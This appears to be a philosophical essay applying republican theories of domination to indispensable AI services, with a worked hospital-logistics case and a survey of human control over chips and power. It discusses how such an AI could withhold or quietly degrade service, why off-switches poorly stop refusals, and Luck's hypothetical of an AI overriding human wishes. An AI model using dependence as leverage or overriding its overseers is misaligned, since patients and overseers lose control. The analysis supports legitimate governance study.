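# Reciprocal power as a check on AI that society cannot do without

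## What is domination, and what two remedies do republicans offer?

Republicanism, as political philosophers use the word, is a theory of freedom. It goes back to ancient Rome, where writers contrasted the free citizen with the slave, who lived under a master's will. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit led its revival in recent decades. Its central claim is that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if they never do. Republicans call this condition domination. On the rival view, which Isaiah Berlin made famous, only actual interference takes freedom away.

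The theory is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because a society can come to depend on a service it does not control. An AI service would be indispensable if hospitals, banks and electricity grids ran on it, its sudden loss would do serious harm, and no adequate substitute were ready. Whoever could stop, slow or degrade it would have power over everyone who relied on it. People also have power over an AI, because they currently control the computing hardware (compute), electricity, maintenance and retraining it needs.

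Republicans offer two remedies for one-sided power. Reciprocal power gives the weaker party enough power over the stronger to defend itself or to punish interference. Constitutional provision subjects the stronger party to rules that an authority can enforce. Whether human control of an AI's inputs could work as reciprocal power, and for how long, depends on exactly what problem the remedy has to solve.

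### The conditions of domination

In *Freedom as Antipower* (1996; republished in Portuguese as *Liberdade como antipoder*, 2010), Pettit writes that one person dominates another to the extent that she has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

The capacity to interfere has to be ready for use. If a crowd of people could interfere with you only once they got organised, Pettit calls this virtual domination. "With impunity" means that the victim cannot hit back, no authority punishes the interference, and the interferer owes nobody an explanation. "At will" means that the interferer can begin whenever she likes, without waiting for some independent condition that would make the act legitimate. Domination may cover only "certain choices", as when an employer dominates a worker only in the workplace. Impunity and discretion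 also come in degrees, so domination can vary in intensity as well as scope.

Remedies can address different parts of this definition. Someone with power over another can't interfere with impunity if the victim can strike back or a court punishes the interference. A rule that permits interference only in stated circumstances prevents them from interfering at will.

In his 1997 book, Pettit described the dominating kind of interference as arbitrary, meaning that the interferer need not take account of the interests or opinions of the people affected. By 2012 he preferred to call it uncontrolled, or, in the wording that Luck (2024) quotes in *Freedom, AI and God*, "uncontrolled by the person on the receiving end". Linger (2017), in *Resisting the Global Leviathan*, a doctoral thesis on domination across borders, attributes the change partly to the misleading modern connotations of "arbitrary".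 The newer wording makes domination depend on who controls the interference, so a ruler who serves my interests according to his own view of them still dominates me if I have no way to stop him. The older wording could be read as excluding a ruler who reliably served people's interests.

The most recent statement is Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), written for a September colloquium at New York University. Pettit counts four things as interference: removing an option, replacing it with a different one (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. He limits republican complaints to inadequate security in the basic liberties, the choices that people need to flourish in their society. Security is adequate when people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Law need not supply all of that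 security. Social norms, or the prospect that others will shun an offender, can sometimes be enough.

### The kindly master

Republicans and Berlin's followers disagree about the slave with a kind master. The master never beats him, never gives an unwelcome order and lets him come and go. On Berlin's view it is hard to say what freedom this slave lacks, since nobody interferes with him. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, calls him the "lucky slave" and explains that Pettit uses him to reject the view that freedom is non-interference. Pettit takes this idea from the eighteenth-century republican Richard Price, who held that people under a master's power are not free, however fairly and kindly he treats them. The master has power over the slave because he could interfere, and the slave does as he likes only because the master lets him.

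Two modern examples are less dramatic. In one, an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government lets her say what she wants at election time. Pettit describes her as having latitude of speech without liberty of speech. The other example adapts Berlin's image of freedom as a set of open doors. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, asks the reader to imagine that every door is open but a doorkeeper stands by, able to shut any of them at his discretion. Pettit calls this standby control and holds that the doorkeeper is in charge even on the days when he does nothing.

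In 1996 Pettit argued that whether a master's kindness makes a difference depends on what it consists in. If the master accepts a code of honour and knows that others can call him to account under it, he cannot interfere with complete impunity, and his power is somewhat less intense. If he simply has harmless inclinations, everyone under him remains at his mercy. By 2012 Pettit took a stricter view. He argued that a person who comes to believe that interfering would be wrong may still do it out of weakness or malice, because the option remains open to him.

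Critics object that the republican definition of domination is too broad. A strong man could overpower his weaker neighbours, and a nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. If the mere ability to do such things is domination, then domination is everywhere and hardly worth complaining about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018, revised 2025) collects several objections of this sort, including the worry that any group of people could gang up on anyone. One answer in that literature is that only the ability to interfere without risking sanctions counts. Republicans can therefore say that laws against domestic abuse reduce domination, because abusers risk punishment even though abuse remains possible.

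Pettit's 2026 answer distinguishes an agent who can interfere now from the possibility that such an agent might appear. A power that already exists is a ground for complaint, however unlikely its use, while a power that might arise is a risk that deserves concern in proportion to its probability. An AI company whose service might become indispensable therefore poses a risk of domination, but one that already runs such a service and could cut people off at will and with impunity dominates them now, even if it is very unlikely to do so.

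### When withholding help is interference

Pettit's 1996 account of interference covers both a master who whips a slave and a supplier who stops supplying. He defines interference as a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's situation of choice by reducing the range of options, changing what the person expects to gain from them, or taking control of what follows from them. Whether an act makes things worse depends on a baseline set by the context.

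Pettit counts some omissions as interference. His examples are a pharmacist who, for no good reason, refuses to sell a medicine that a customer urgently needs, and a judge who, out of spite, refuses to consider a more lenient sentence that the law allows. He also counts a pharmacist who agrees to sell the medicine only on extortionate terms, because the patient could ordinarily have had it at the normal price. Pettit also lists resources that give one person power over another. They include physical strength, money, political authority, access to information, and being the only doctor or the only police officer around, whose help other people may need in an emergency. The doctor has this power even over healthy neighbours, who already have reason to keep on her good side.

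These conditions give a rough test of when a refusal is interference. An accident, such as a power failure that takes an AI service down, doesn't count because interference has to be more or less intentional. Unlike the pharmacist's refusal, one made for a good reason, such as a forged prescription or an empty shelf, doesn't count either. If there is another pharmacy next door, the customer only has to take a short walk. And someone who declines to offer an extra, such as a stranger who won't lend me money, leaves the other person's options as they were. Pettit makes a related point about rewards, that an offer one is free to reject adds an option without replacing any, so a person who never makes the offer has taken nothing away.

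In hard cases, whether an act counts as interference depends on the baseline it is judged against. Niko Kolodny, the critic whom Pettit answers in the 2026 paper, thinks that interference means either invading someone's body or property or leaving them with worse choices than they are entitled to. Pettit remarks that this is not very different from his own view, but the difference could matter a good deal for a service contract. When a company ends a contract on terms the customer signed, it has only refused to continue if the baseline is what the customer is entitled to, but the same act can be interference if the baseline is what people have come to count on.

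Pettit's examples from 1996 point towards the second reading. He says that I interfere with you if I deliberately occupy the only telephone box to stop you making a call, even if I am within my rights, or if I deliberately cut my prices to take away your customers. So a legal right to stop an AI service would not settle whether stopping it is interference. On this account, deliberately withdrawing an indispensable AI service, for no good reason, from people who have arranged their work and medical care around it is interference like the pharmacist's. Slowing or degrading the service leaves people with a worse option than they had, and a credible threat to do so may be enough to count as interference. An operator (the company or body that runs the AI and can stop or change it) may have excellent reasons each time it restricts service, but whether it dominates people depends on whether it could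 also do so without such reasons.

### Reciprocal power and constitutional provision

In 1996 Pettit thought that institutions could reduce domination without creating more of it. He called the result antipower, meaning a person's secure control over her own fate that does not depend on luck, cunning or charm. He rejected the view that power is a fixed quantity which people can at best share fairly. He also rejected the obvious way to help the weak, which is to put them in charge of the strong, because it moves the domination somewhere else.

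In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit distinguished two strategies, reciprocal power and constitutional provision. Reciprocal power makes the parties' resources more equal, so that the person who was at another's mercy can defend herself or make the other party worse off for interfering. The reasoning, given in the 1996 paper, is that neither side dominates the other when each has power over the other, a claim Andreas Schmidt has since challenged. Constitutional provision introduces an authority without changing the weaker party's own strength. If this authority can punish the stronger party for any interference, the stronger party can no longer interfere with impunity and so loses its power over the weaker one.

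Pettit argues that the authority need not become a new master. A police officer or a judge can interfere with people without dominating them, provided that the officials cannot do so at will and with impunity. The law must either give them no discretion or expose them to appeals and sanctions if they misuse the discretion they have. Pettit calls this a big condition, and it has to hold at every level of authority. A judge who faithfully applies a discriminatory law may have no arbitrary power of her own, but the legislature that can pass such laws against a group still dominates that group.

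Linger reports two reasons why Pettit preferred constitutional provision. In *Republicanism*, Pettit thought that if individuals had to rely on countervailing power, they would end up in a war of all against all that left everyone less free. In his 2012 book, he argued that the strong cannot cure domination by promising to behave, because they could still break the promise, and that only external checks can remove that option or put it out of their minds. According to Linger, this conclusion led Pettit to favour an authority such as the state.

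The second argument gives less support to that preference than it may seem to. It rules out relying on good intentions, but a victim who can retaliate is also an external check, so the argument is compatible with both remedies. The preference therefore rests mainly on the fear of a war of all against all, in which large numbers of individuals each arm themselves against all the others. States have no common authority that can discipline them all, and Pettit wrote in 2010 that weaker countries should form blocs to counterbalance the stronger ones, alongside a set of global norms. Linger finds this hard to reconcile with the earlier book. It may only show that Pettit's objection to countervailing power depends on who the parties are and whether anybody has authority over them. A society that faces one indispensable AI is not much like a crowd of individuals, so the objection does not automatically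 apply to it.

In the 1996 paper, Pettit sorts institutions differently, into those that protect the weak from the resources of the strong, those that regulate how the strong use their resources, and those that empower the weak by giving them new resources. He counts as protection a defence system that does not itself threaten people, criminal justice, and a rule of law that even a parliamentary majority cannot alter as it pleases. Empowerment is close to reciprocal power, while protection and regulation belong mostly to constitutional provision, but the categories do not match exactly. For example, a vigilant trade union, which Pettit mentions as a check on employers, is the workers' own resource, but its ability to strike may depend on a law that the state enforces. For an indispensable AI, protection could mean keeping a fallback service ready, regulation could mean a legal duty to give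 notice before any cut-off, and empowerment could mean public control over some of the electricity or hardware on which the AI runs. Pettit thinks the three kinds of measure are compatible, but he warns that some may backfire and leaves the best mixture to empirical research.

### The friendly superintelligence

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies the example of the kindly master to AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He addresses people who fear that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might enslave or destroy humanity, and who hope to prevent this by giving it friendly motives. Sparrow does not claim to know how likely superintelligence is, and takes the prospect as given for the sake of argument.

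Sparrow's reasoning follows Pettit closely. A superintelligence would be able to interfere in human choices. Friendly motives would make it reluctant to use that ability but would not remove it. People would depend on its goodwill, as even a well-treated pet depends on its owner's. They would also have a strong incentive to pander to it, which Sparrow takes as a sign that they had lost the standing of equals.

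Sparrow considers two ways a superintelligent AI might avoid dominating people. First, it might consult them before it acts and do what they ask. Sparrow answers that a government's power is compatible with its citizens' liberty only if it listens to them and they can also stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. The literature on superintelligence assumes that such a machine could defeat human attempts to limit its power. Second, designers might ensure that the AI never wants to act against human interests. Sparrow replies that it could still harm people if it wanted to. People would be free only if it could not harm them, presumably because its design made the desire impossible. He doubts that humans could build such limits into a superintelligence, and wonders whether a thing with hardwired desires would be an agent at all. Fixed motives would also make permanent any mistakes its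 makers had made about human interests.

Sparrow's argument depends heavily on the premise that nobody could check a superintelligence, which he adopts from the writers he criticises and does not defend. The premise does not cover an AI that society cannot do without but that still needs people to power and repair it. People might have the means to resist such an AI that Sparrow assumes they lack. If so, republicans could not judge the AI until someone had shown whether those means work.

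Morgan Luck's reply, also in *AI & Society*, disputes Sparrow's conclusion that friendly superintelligence would be bad for us, but not the diagnosis behind it. Luck applies Sparrow's argument to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere without human control, and nobody could remove God from power. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore wish that God did not exist. People who would rather that God did exist must reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the premise that we should want to be free without qualification.

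Luck supports this with a story about the far future. Humanity has grown rich and decadent with the help of its AI, and decides to strike first at every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one version, the AI cannot act against human wishes, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate sentient life everywhere. In the other, the AI prevents this. Luck argues that the second future is better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it. He also cites Anca Gheaus's claim that parents cannot give children adequate care without some power to dominate them. He concludes that we should want to be optimally free, meaning as free as possible given a dominator who interferes only when that is the right thing to do.

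The reply works only for a dominator of that kind, and Luck says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be one. If it were not, the people under it could do nothing about it, which was the original republican complaint. The parallel also offers little reassurance about companies, which nobody considers perfectly good. Luck has a fair point against Sparrow on hardwiring, though. A decent person may be incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and still be an agent. An AI incapable of wanting to withhold its service might likewise be an agent without being a master. This fits even Pettit's strict 2012 view, on which an inner restraint ends domination only if it disables the agent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, in the manner of a deep-seated neurosis.

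### Must a dominator be an agent?

Sparrow's machine has desires and makes decisions. It is much less clear that existing AI systems do, and for Pettit this determines whether they can dominate anyone. In 1996 he insisted that the dominating party is always an agent, whether a person or a corporate or collective body, and never merely a system or network. Natural obstacles such as bad weather limit what people can do, but only another agent's control makes a choice unfree in his sense.

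Companies clearly pass this test. Kolodny would prefer republicans to worry about subordination, meaning inferior rank, but he thinks a person can be subordinate only to another individual human being, and that ranking a person below a collective is a kind of category mistake. Domination isn't limited to relations between individuals, so it is the better concept for the power of a firm, and possibly of a machine.

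In the 2026 paper, Pettit defines an agent functionally, as a system that can reliably bring about some goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. Some agents work out new plans as situations arise, like a town council that tries to reduce dangers to the public. Others have a stock of ready plans, like lifesavers on a beach. Pettit applies the definition to individuals and collectives. It does not mention consciousness or a human body, and an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, revising its plan when something fails, could arguably satisfy it.

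He adds a harder condition to meet, that a dominator must be aware of its power. Someone who does not know he has the means to interfere does not, strictly speaking, have the power to interfere. An AI would therefore have to represent, in some sense, that people depend on it and that it could withhold what they need, and it would have to be able to act on this at its own will. A model that refuses a request because its developers trained it to refuse is a doubtful case. It is debatable whether any present system meets all these conditions, and the answer may differ between systems.

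Some political theorists would drop the requirement that whoever dominates must be an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses and delivery firms in which algorithms have replaced human supervisors. The software assigns workloads, and it cuts the paid hours of workers who fall short of its efficiency standards or fires them. The workers typically have no way to contest the outcome. To theorists of structural domination, this looks like domination that no agent carries out. Republicans usually respond that people dominate others *through* systems. An algorithm or an institution is a source of power, and the power belongs to an agent who uses it.

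The response is persuasive in the warehouse case, where the worker can direct the complaint at the firm, which chose the software, profits from it and could replace it tomorrow. It is less obviously right where no one can change the system. Pettit faced a similar puzzle in 1996 about traditional discriminatory laws that nobody now living can change. He suggested that the laws' dead authors still dominate people, or else that some future parliament or church leader will always be able to change the laws and so counts as a dominator in the background. In any event, he thought, such laws help the better-off to dominate the worse-off. The suggestion about the dead is strained, but the one about people who could make a change but don't applies easily to an automated service, which usually has an operator who can change its terms.

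If today's AI systems are not agents, the power to withhold an indispensable AI service belongs to whoever runs it. The operator's control over compute, electricity and retraining is then part of its power over the public, and a check on the operator has to come from elsewhere, such as its customers, its suppliers or the state.

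## Does equal power end domination or make it mutual?

The case for reciprocal power rests on a short argument in Pettit's 1996 paper. Suppose X has power over Y in one way and Y has power over X in another. Each can then retaliate if the other interferes, so neither can interfere with impunity. Neither has power over the other without qualification, and neither dominates. Pettit cites the seventh chapter of Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable*, a book about what people owe to those who depend on them. If he is right, the total amount of power is not fixed, because equal powers can cancel out.

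The argument addresses only one of his conditions for domination. Because Y can hit back, X can no longer interfere with impunity, but X can still interfere at will. Impunity also comes in degrees, so a small penalty for interfering would make X's power over Y only slightly less intense. Only a heavy and reliable penalty would come close to ending that power.

### Equal power in the Wild West

Andreas Schmidt disputes the argument in *Domination without Inequality?* (2018). In his Wild West case, everyone is such a good shot that whoever fires first will almost certainly kill. Nobody avenges the dead, and there is no law under which to prosecute the killer. Power is perfectly equal, yet anyone can kill anyone else with impunity. Pettit infers from X and Y having power over each other that each can retaliate against the other. That inference fails in Wild West because if X fires first, Y will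 almost certainly be dead and unable to retaliate. Schmidt calls this mutual domination, in which the parties have roughly equal power but each still depends on the other's will.

Whether Y's power protects her depends on what she can do about X's interference, and when. Schmidt distinguishes three kinds of control. Preventive control is the power to block an interference beforehand, abortive control is the power to end it once it has begun, and responsive control is the power to retaliate afterwards. A strong lock gives a householder preventive control over burglars. An alarm that brings the neighbours running gives her abortive control, and knowing where the burglar lives might give her responsive control. In Wild West, the victim has no time to interrupt the shot and no chance to retaliate. She can prevent it only by shooting first, which means doing to the other person what she feared.

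Schmidt also uses a case called Night Watch to argue that control is weak when it is too burdensome to exercise. The reasoning can be reconstructed with a householder who has no lock and can keep burglars out only by sitting up every night. She can't do this for long without ruining the life she is trying to protect, and burglars who know this can wait until she stops. So the strength of the weaker party's control depends both on whether she could block, interrupt or punish an interference and on how much she would have to sacrifice each time.

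Retaliation also restrains only a rational opponent. It gives the other side a reason not to interfere, but someone who is reckless, mistaken or indifferent to his own survival may ignore that reason. Pettit's 1996 paper lists a reputation for being intractable, and in the extreme case irrational, among the resources that give one person power over another, because it allows its owner to force a hard bargain. Two parties with identical weapons may then have unequal power, since the one who seems less likely to be deterred can demand more.

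In other examples from Schmidt, each party can harm the other. The parties can destroy each other in Symmetrical Destruction and MAD (mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine), and they hold damaging information about each other in Powerful Information. These cases are harder for Schmidt than Wild West, because a state that can launch its missiles after an attack, or a colleague who can reveal one secret in return for another, does have responsive control. MAD is close to what Pettit described in 1996. Each side can severely punish interference, and as long as both are sensible, interference may never happen. Schmidt argues that each side's safety still depends on the other remaining sensible, which it cannot control.

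He also argues that people with equal power remain under pressure to placate each other, and republicans have always treated flattery as a symptom of domination. Pettit quotes John Milton on the bowing and cringing of a monarch's subjects, and Mary Wollstonecraft on the petty tricks and cunning that wives used because they depended on their husbands. In Wild West, everyone has reason to charm everyone else and to laugh at their bad jokes. Nobody is a servant, but people still watch their words because of what others could do to them.

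Schmidt concludes that republicans should try to reduce the power people have over one another rather than balance it, and he applies this to gun control. If equal power were enough to end domination, arming everyone would be as good a remedy as disarming everyone. But people are less exposed to each other's will in a society with few guns than in one where everybody carries a gun, even if power is equal in both.

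One might object that courts have the same weakness as retaliation, but this narrows Schmidt's conclusion without defeating it. A murder trial comes after the murder, and the threat of prison, like the threat of retaliation, deters only people who think about consequences. So if responsive control cannot end domination, much of what Pettit calls constitutional provision cannot end it either. But a court can act even when the victim is dead, and the victim doesn't have to bear the burden of retaliating or be strong enough to do it. The police can also take away weapons beforehand or interrupt an attack. Law can therefore supply preventive and abortive control as well, while a balance of weapons often supplies only responsive control.

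### The case for requiring unequal power

Until recently, most theorists thought that domination requires unequal power, either as part of its definition or as a consequence of it. The original entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy called domination an "unconstrained, unjust imbalance of power". The 2025 revision describes it as unconstrained, unjust power and says only that it typically involves imbalances.

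Callum Zavos MacRae (2024), in *Does domination require unequal power?*, defends the older view that it does. He agrees that the Wild West case separates arbitrary power from unjust inequality of power, which usually go together, but he thinks domination depends on the inequality. He argues by asking what else theorists would have to give up if they followed Schmidt.

Anyone who says that equally powerful people can dominate each other would lose much of the usual vocabulary for domination. Theorists normally say that domination denies people equal status, so that they can't stand tall and look others in the eye. They also describe it as subordination, servitude or mastery, and say that it creates objectionable pressure to ingratiate oneself. MacRae argues that none of these descriptions fits people with exactly equal power, such as those in the Wild West case, where it is hard to see who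 the master is.

MacRae also argues that if Wild West counted as domination, the concept would no longer identify what is wrong in the cases for which philosophers developed it. The kindly master, the decent husband in a patriarchal society and the benevolent despot do no harm, and republicans claim to explain why their power is objectionable anyway. MacRae thinks that inferior status, subjugation and ingratiation are central to that explanation, but an account that covers Wild West has to leave them out because they are absent there. He adds that it would be much harder to maintain that domination is always objectionable on the face of it, because equals can have arbitrary power over each other that it would seem strange to complain about.

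He claims only that theorists who want to keep the familiar features of domination must also require unequal power. He doesn't call Schmidt's position incoherent, since someone could accept all these revisions and work with a very different concept. He also thinks arbitrary power could be relevant, since arbitrariness may be what makes an inequality of power unjust.

### What was wrong with the kindly master?

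Changing the example is one way to test MacRae's argument. Suppose the slave of a kindly master acquires a weapon as deadly as the master's, so that each can now kill the other. The slave has gained something important, which MacRae can explain. He no longer needs the master's permission to leave, and it would be odd to keep calling him a slave. But Schmidt can explain why the man is still afraid, since the master could kill him tomorrow if his mood changed, and the man has no more control over that mood than he had before.

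This suggests that the original example contained two complaints, one about rank and one about exposure to another person's will. In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes them as Kolodny's subordination and his own domination. He concedes that slavery and caste motivate both complaints, and quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of such cases is "heavily overdetermined". His reply to Kolodny also counts against MacRae's argument from the kindly master. If the example involves several wrongs, the fact that inferior status is one of them doesn't show that domination consists in it.

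Pettit's present definition requires only that another agent can interfere at will, "or more or less at will", whatever the parties' relative power. He also wants people's security in their basic liberties to be both equal and adequate, and in Wild West it is equal but inadequate. His test is whether people can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The gunslingers may have no reason for deference, but they have excellent reasons for fear. So Wild West is unacceptable on his 2026 view, and his definition suggests that the reason is domination.

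Some passages in the paper suggest instead that domination requires unequal power. Pettit describes the state's main job as reducing the asymmetries of power that make domination possible, and he expects that without law some people would have an asymmetric power to interfere with others. He also says that free people relate to one another as equals, and notes the link with relational egalitarianism, the view that justice is chiefly about people having equal standing. MacRae could fairly reply that Pettit must drop some of this language if he counts Wild West as domination. That seems a smaller revision than MacRae suggests, though, because the test mentions fear as well as deference, and people can fear someone who has no more power than they do.

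MacRae also overstates the argument about ingratiation. Gunslingers of equal power don't grovel as courtiers do, but they still have to keep on good terms with people whose will they can't control, and that was a large part of Wollstonecraft's complaint. MacRae is right that servility expresses inferior rank, but some of the pressure to be servile comes from danger, and equality doesn't remove that pressure.

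It is unclear whether equal power means equal in total or equal in each area of life. Pettit's original argument gave X power over Y "in one way" and Y power over X in another, and his definition of domination covers only certain choices. Suppose a factory owner can sack a worker on a whim, while the worker owns the owner's house and can evict him just as freely. Their total power may be equal, but the owner is far stronger at work and the worker far stronger at home. If MacRae's condition applies to the total, neither dominates the other. If it applies to each area of life, each dominates the other in one of them, and mutual domination is possible even though domination requires unequal power. Pettit would ask whether the threat of eviction restrains the owner at work. If it does, neither man can act with impunity in either place.

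Equality may also change from moment to moment, since two gunslingers are equal only until one of them draws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Andreas Bengtson that Schmidt's cases actually involve unequal power. *Republicanism and/or Relational Egalitarianism?* (Bengtson 2022) mainly addresses another of Schmidt's claims, that relational egalitarianism is inadequate because its proponents cannot object to mutual domination. Bengtson replies that, on a plausible understanding of the theory, they can. If he is right, people who care mostly about equal standing also have a reason to worry about Wild West, and it matters less whether its inhabitants count as dominated.

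Dorothea Gädeke would look beyond the two parties to the social structure around them. She asks whether a mugger dominates the person he robs. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains her view with the example of a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South and robs an elderly slaver. For the moment he can do what he likes to the old man, but it would be perverse to call him the dominator, because law and custom treat him as property and protect the slaver. Gädeke says that such a robber has only an opportunistic capacity to interfere. Icardi (2025) explains in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* that, on this view, being able to interfere at will is not enough for domination unless the ability rests on a structural asymmetry of power. Pettit disagrees, saying in a footnote to the 2026 paper that a mugger with little power in general can still dominate you while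 the opportunity lasts.

### An AI that runs hospital logistics

Suppose an AI system runs a hospital's logistics. It orders drugs and blood, assigns beds, books operating theatres and dispatches ambulances. The staff who once did this work have left, and it would take days to organise a substitute. The hospital's engineers can switch the system off. Suppose also that the AI meets Pettit's conditions for being a dominator, since otherwise its power over the hospital would belong to its operator. The hospital freely chose to install the system, but on Pettit's account a relationship that began with consent can still be one of domination.

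The engineers have preventive control only in the sense that a gunslinger does. They can switch the AI off before it does any harm, but doing so causes the loss they fear. By the reasoning of Night Watch, control that is so damaging to use is weak.

How much their abortive control helps depends on what the AI is doing. Cutting the power will stop an AI that is sending ambulances to the wrong addresses, but it won't get blood ordered if the AI has stopped ordering it. A switch can't make a machine work, so it is nearly useless for ending a refusal to work. This seriously limits reciprocal power over an indispensable service, because withholding is the interference people have most reason to fear from it.

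The engineers can still retaliate by turning the AI off, or keeping it off, in response to what it has done. This may restrain the AI if it has some reason to avoid being switched off and believes that they would do it. They also have to notice that something is wrong. Pettit says that people usually know when they are in someone's power, except when they are being manipulated behind the scenes. If an AI let the waiting list for hip operations grow a little each month, there might be nothing definite to retaliate for. Other things that people control, such as maintenance and retraining, may take effect more slowly than cutting off the electricity or be easier to use selectively, which would change how much harm using each one would do.

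Suppose the AI can't stop the engineers from reaching its off switch. Then it has no preventive or abortive control over being turned off, and once it is off it can't retaliate. It still has some control over the engineers, because they can't turn it off without the hospital losing its logistics, and so they don't act with impunity. The prospect of that loss may restrain them more reliably than a threat would, since it doesn't depend on the AI being willing or able to carry anything out.

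The patients have the most to lose, but they don't control the switch. Most of them have at best a virtual power over the AI, in Pettit's sense, because they aren't organised to act together. They might be better placed if they, the engineers and the electricity company formed what Frank Lovett calls a latent team, a group that has already solved the problem of acting together or is about to. Otherwise the patients depend on the engineers' will as well as the AI's.

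By Pettit's 1996 argument, neither the AI nor the engineers can have complete power over the other, because each would face consequences for interfering. If those consequences are severe enough on both sides, there is no domination. His later standard is harder to meet. A patient waiting for a transplant would need adequate security against the AI's power, and an off-switch that also stops the deliveries doesn't seem to provide that security.

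On Schmidt's account, this is mutual domination. The engineers' switch gives the AI a reason to behave, but the patients still depend on how it responds to that reason, and a second off-switch wouldn't change that. Schmidt would advise reducing what the AI can do to them. The hospital could keep some staff in practice at ordering by hand, or divide the work between two systems that don't rely on each other. These measures would also help on Pettit's original argument, because switching the AI off is easier to use as a threat when the hospital can manage better without it.

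MacRae would first have to know whether the two sides are equally powerful. If they are, the patients may be in great danger, but the AI does not dominate them. If the AI could do much more damage to the hospital than the engineers could do to the AI, the inequality may amount to domination if the AI's power is arbitrary. The answer again depends on whether one adds up each side's powers, because the AI is stronger in logistics and the engineers are stronger in electricity. For Gädeke, the AI's ability to stop deliveries might be merely opportunistic, like the mugger's. It would look more like domination if the hospital's rules gave the AI recognised authority over patients, for example by forbidding staff to overrule its decisions about beds.

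The disagreement with MacRae matters less in practice here than it may appear to. He denies that equals can dominate each other, but not that they can be dangerously exposed to each other's will, so a hospital manager who read him carefully would still have every reason to keep a fallback. It would be a mistake to treat a balance of power as proof that the patients are safe. Schmidt's distinctions are more useful for avoiding that mistake because they focus on what the engineers could actually stop and what would be lost by stopping it.

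### Could people dominate the AI?

So far the AI has counted only as a possible dominator. In 1996 Pettit held that the dominated party must be a person or a group of persons, and in 2026 he went along with Kolodny's view that domination matters only when its victims are natural persons. On that view, the engineers do not wrong the AI by controlling its electricity at their discretion. But Pettit sets aside collective victims because their domination matters for its effect on their individual members. That reason would not apply to an AI with moral claims of its own, if there could be one, because it would have no members. If it counted as a person, people who could switch it off at will and with little consequence to themselves would dominate it by Pettit's definition. Their good intentions would not change that, just as the kindly master's do not. Schmidt could then say that the hospital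 has victims on both sides, while MacRae would allow the AI a complaint of domination only if it were the weaker party. Protecting patients by tightening human control of the electricity would make the AI's position worse. Rules on when people may switch it off, and an authority that could hear objections, would at least limit that power without giving it to the AI.

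## What do AI systems need that people control?

The hospital engineers had one switch for one machine, whereas a large AI service in 2026 runs on rented chips in several data centres and draws as much power as a city. Some of its hardware fails every day. Different people control the chips, the electricity, the repairs and the training, and few of them are accountable to the patients or bank customers who use the service.

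These inputs give people reciprocal power only if someone could actually withdraw them. Pettit counts only a capacity that is ready for use, and Schmidt's Night Watch case suggests that control counts for little if using it would ruin the person who holds it. So it matters how soon the loss of an input would take effect, whether it would stop one system or everything in the building, and what users would lose in the meantime. If today's systems are not agents, withdrawing an input puts pressure on the operator rather than the AI, but the AI still physically depends on the input just as much.

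### Running chips

An AI model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers produced by training. The weights do nothing until a computer calculates with them. For the largest models, this requires many specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), joined by fast networks. The chips must run calculations for every answer, so a service that loses them stops within moments.

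*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) explains why AI's need for chips gives power to whoever has them. Users send their instructions over a network that the chips' holder configures, so the holder can shut them out. The holder can pull out the network cable or the plug, though cloud companies normally just block the user's access. Two customers also can't use the same chip capacity at the same time, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public. A hacker may steal some computing time, but the holder can expel the hacker after detecting the intrusion.

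Companies that run AI systems often rent the hardware they need from other companies. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

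At least two parties can usually turn off an AI service that runs on rented computers, the operator and the cloud company that rents them out. The cloud company can close one customer's account without shutting down the others, and the operator can withdraw one model while it continues to serve another. Both can act at once. But neither is the public, and the cloud company may have interests of its own. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic and also develops models that compete with Anthropic's. A cloud company that could cut off a developer at will might become a new dominator, and Pettit warned against remedies that only move domination somewhere else.

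An operator with several landlords is also harder to stop from outside. If one refuses service, the operator can move its most important work to the others, provided they have room. The landlords could stop the service together, but until they organise to do so, their joint power is what Pettit calls virtual.

A landlord could take back some of an AI company's chips instead of cutting it off completely. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its products, which around a billion people use. Losing a small part of its chips might therefore slow the company's research without affecting users. But the company would choose what to cut, and could reduce service to turn users against the landlord.

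Control of chips works best against large-scale services. Whoever controls the big data centres can stop a model from serving a billion people, but may not be able to stop every copy from running. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single copy needs relatively little computing power, which makes it very hard to find the computers running it.

### New chips

If people refused to supply new chips, the chips already installed would keep running. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the installed stock in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips.

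Deliveries would not stop straight away either. A factory makes the logic dies, the parts of the chip that calculate, roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. About eight weeks before shipment, the dies go into a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed them data. On these figures, from Epoch AI, a customer would keep receiving chips for up to four months after the factory stopped making logic dies for it. Refusing to package the dies would shorten the wait to about two months.

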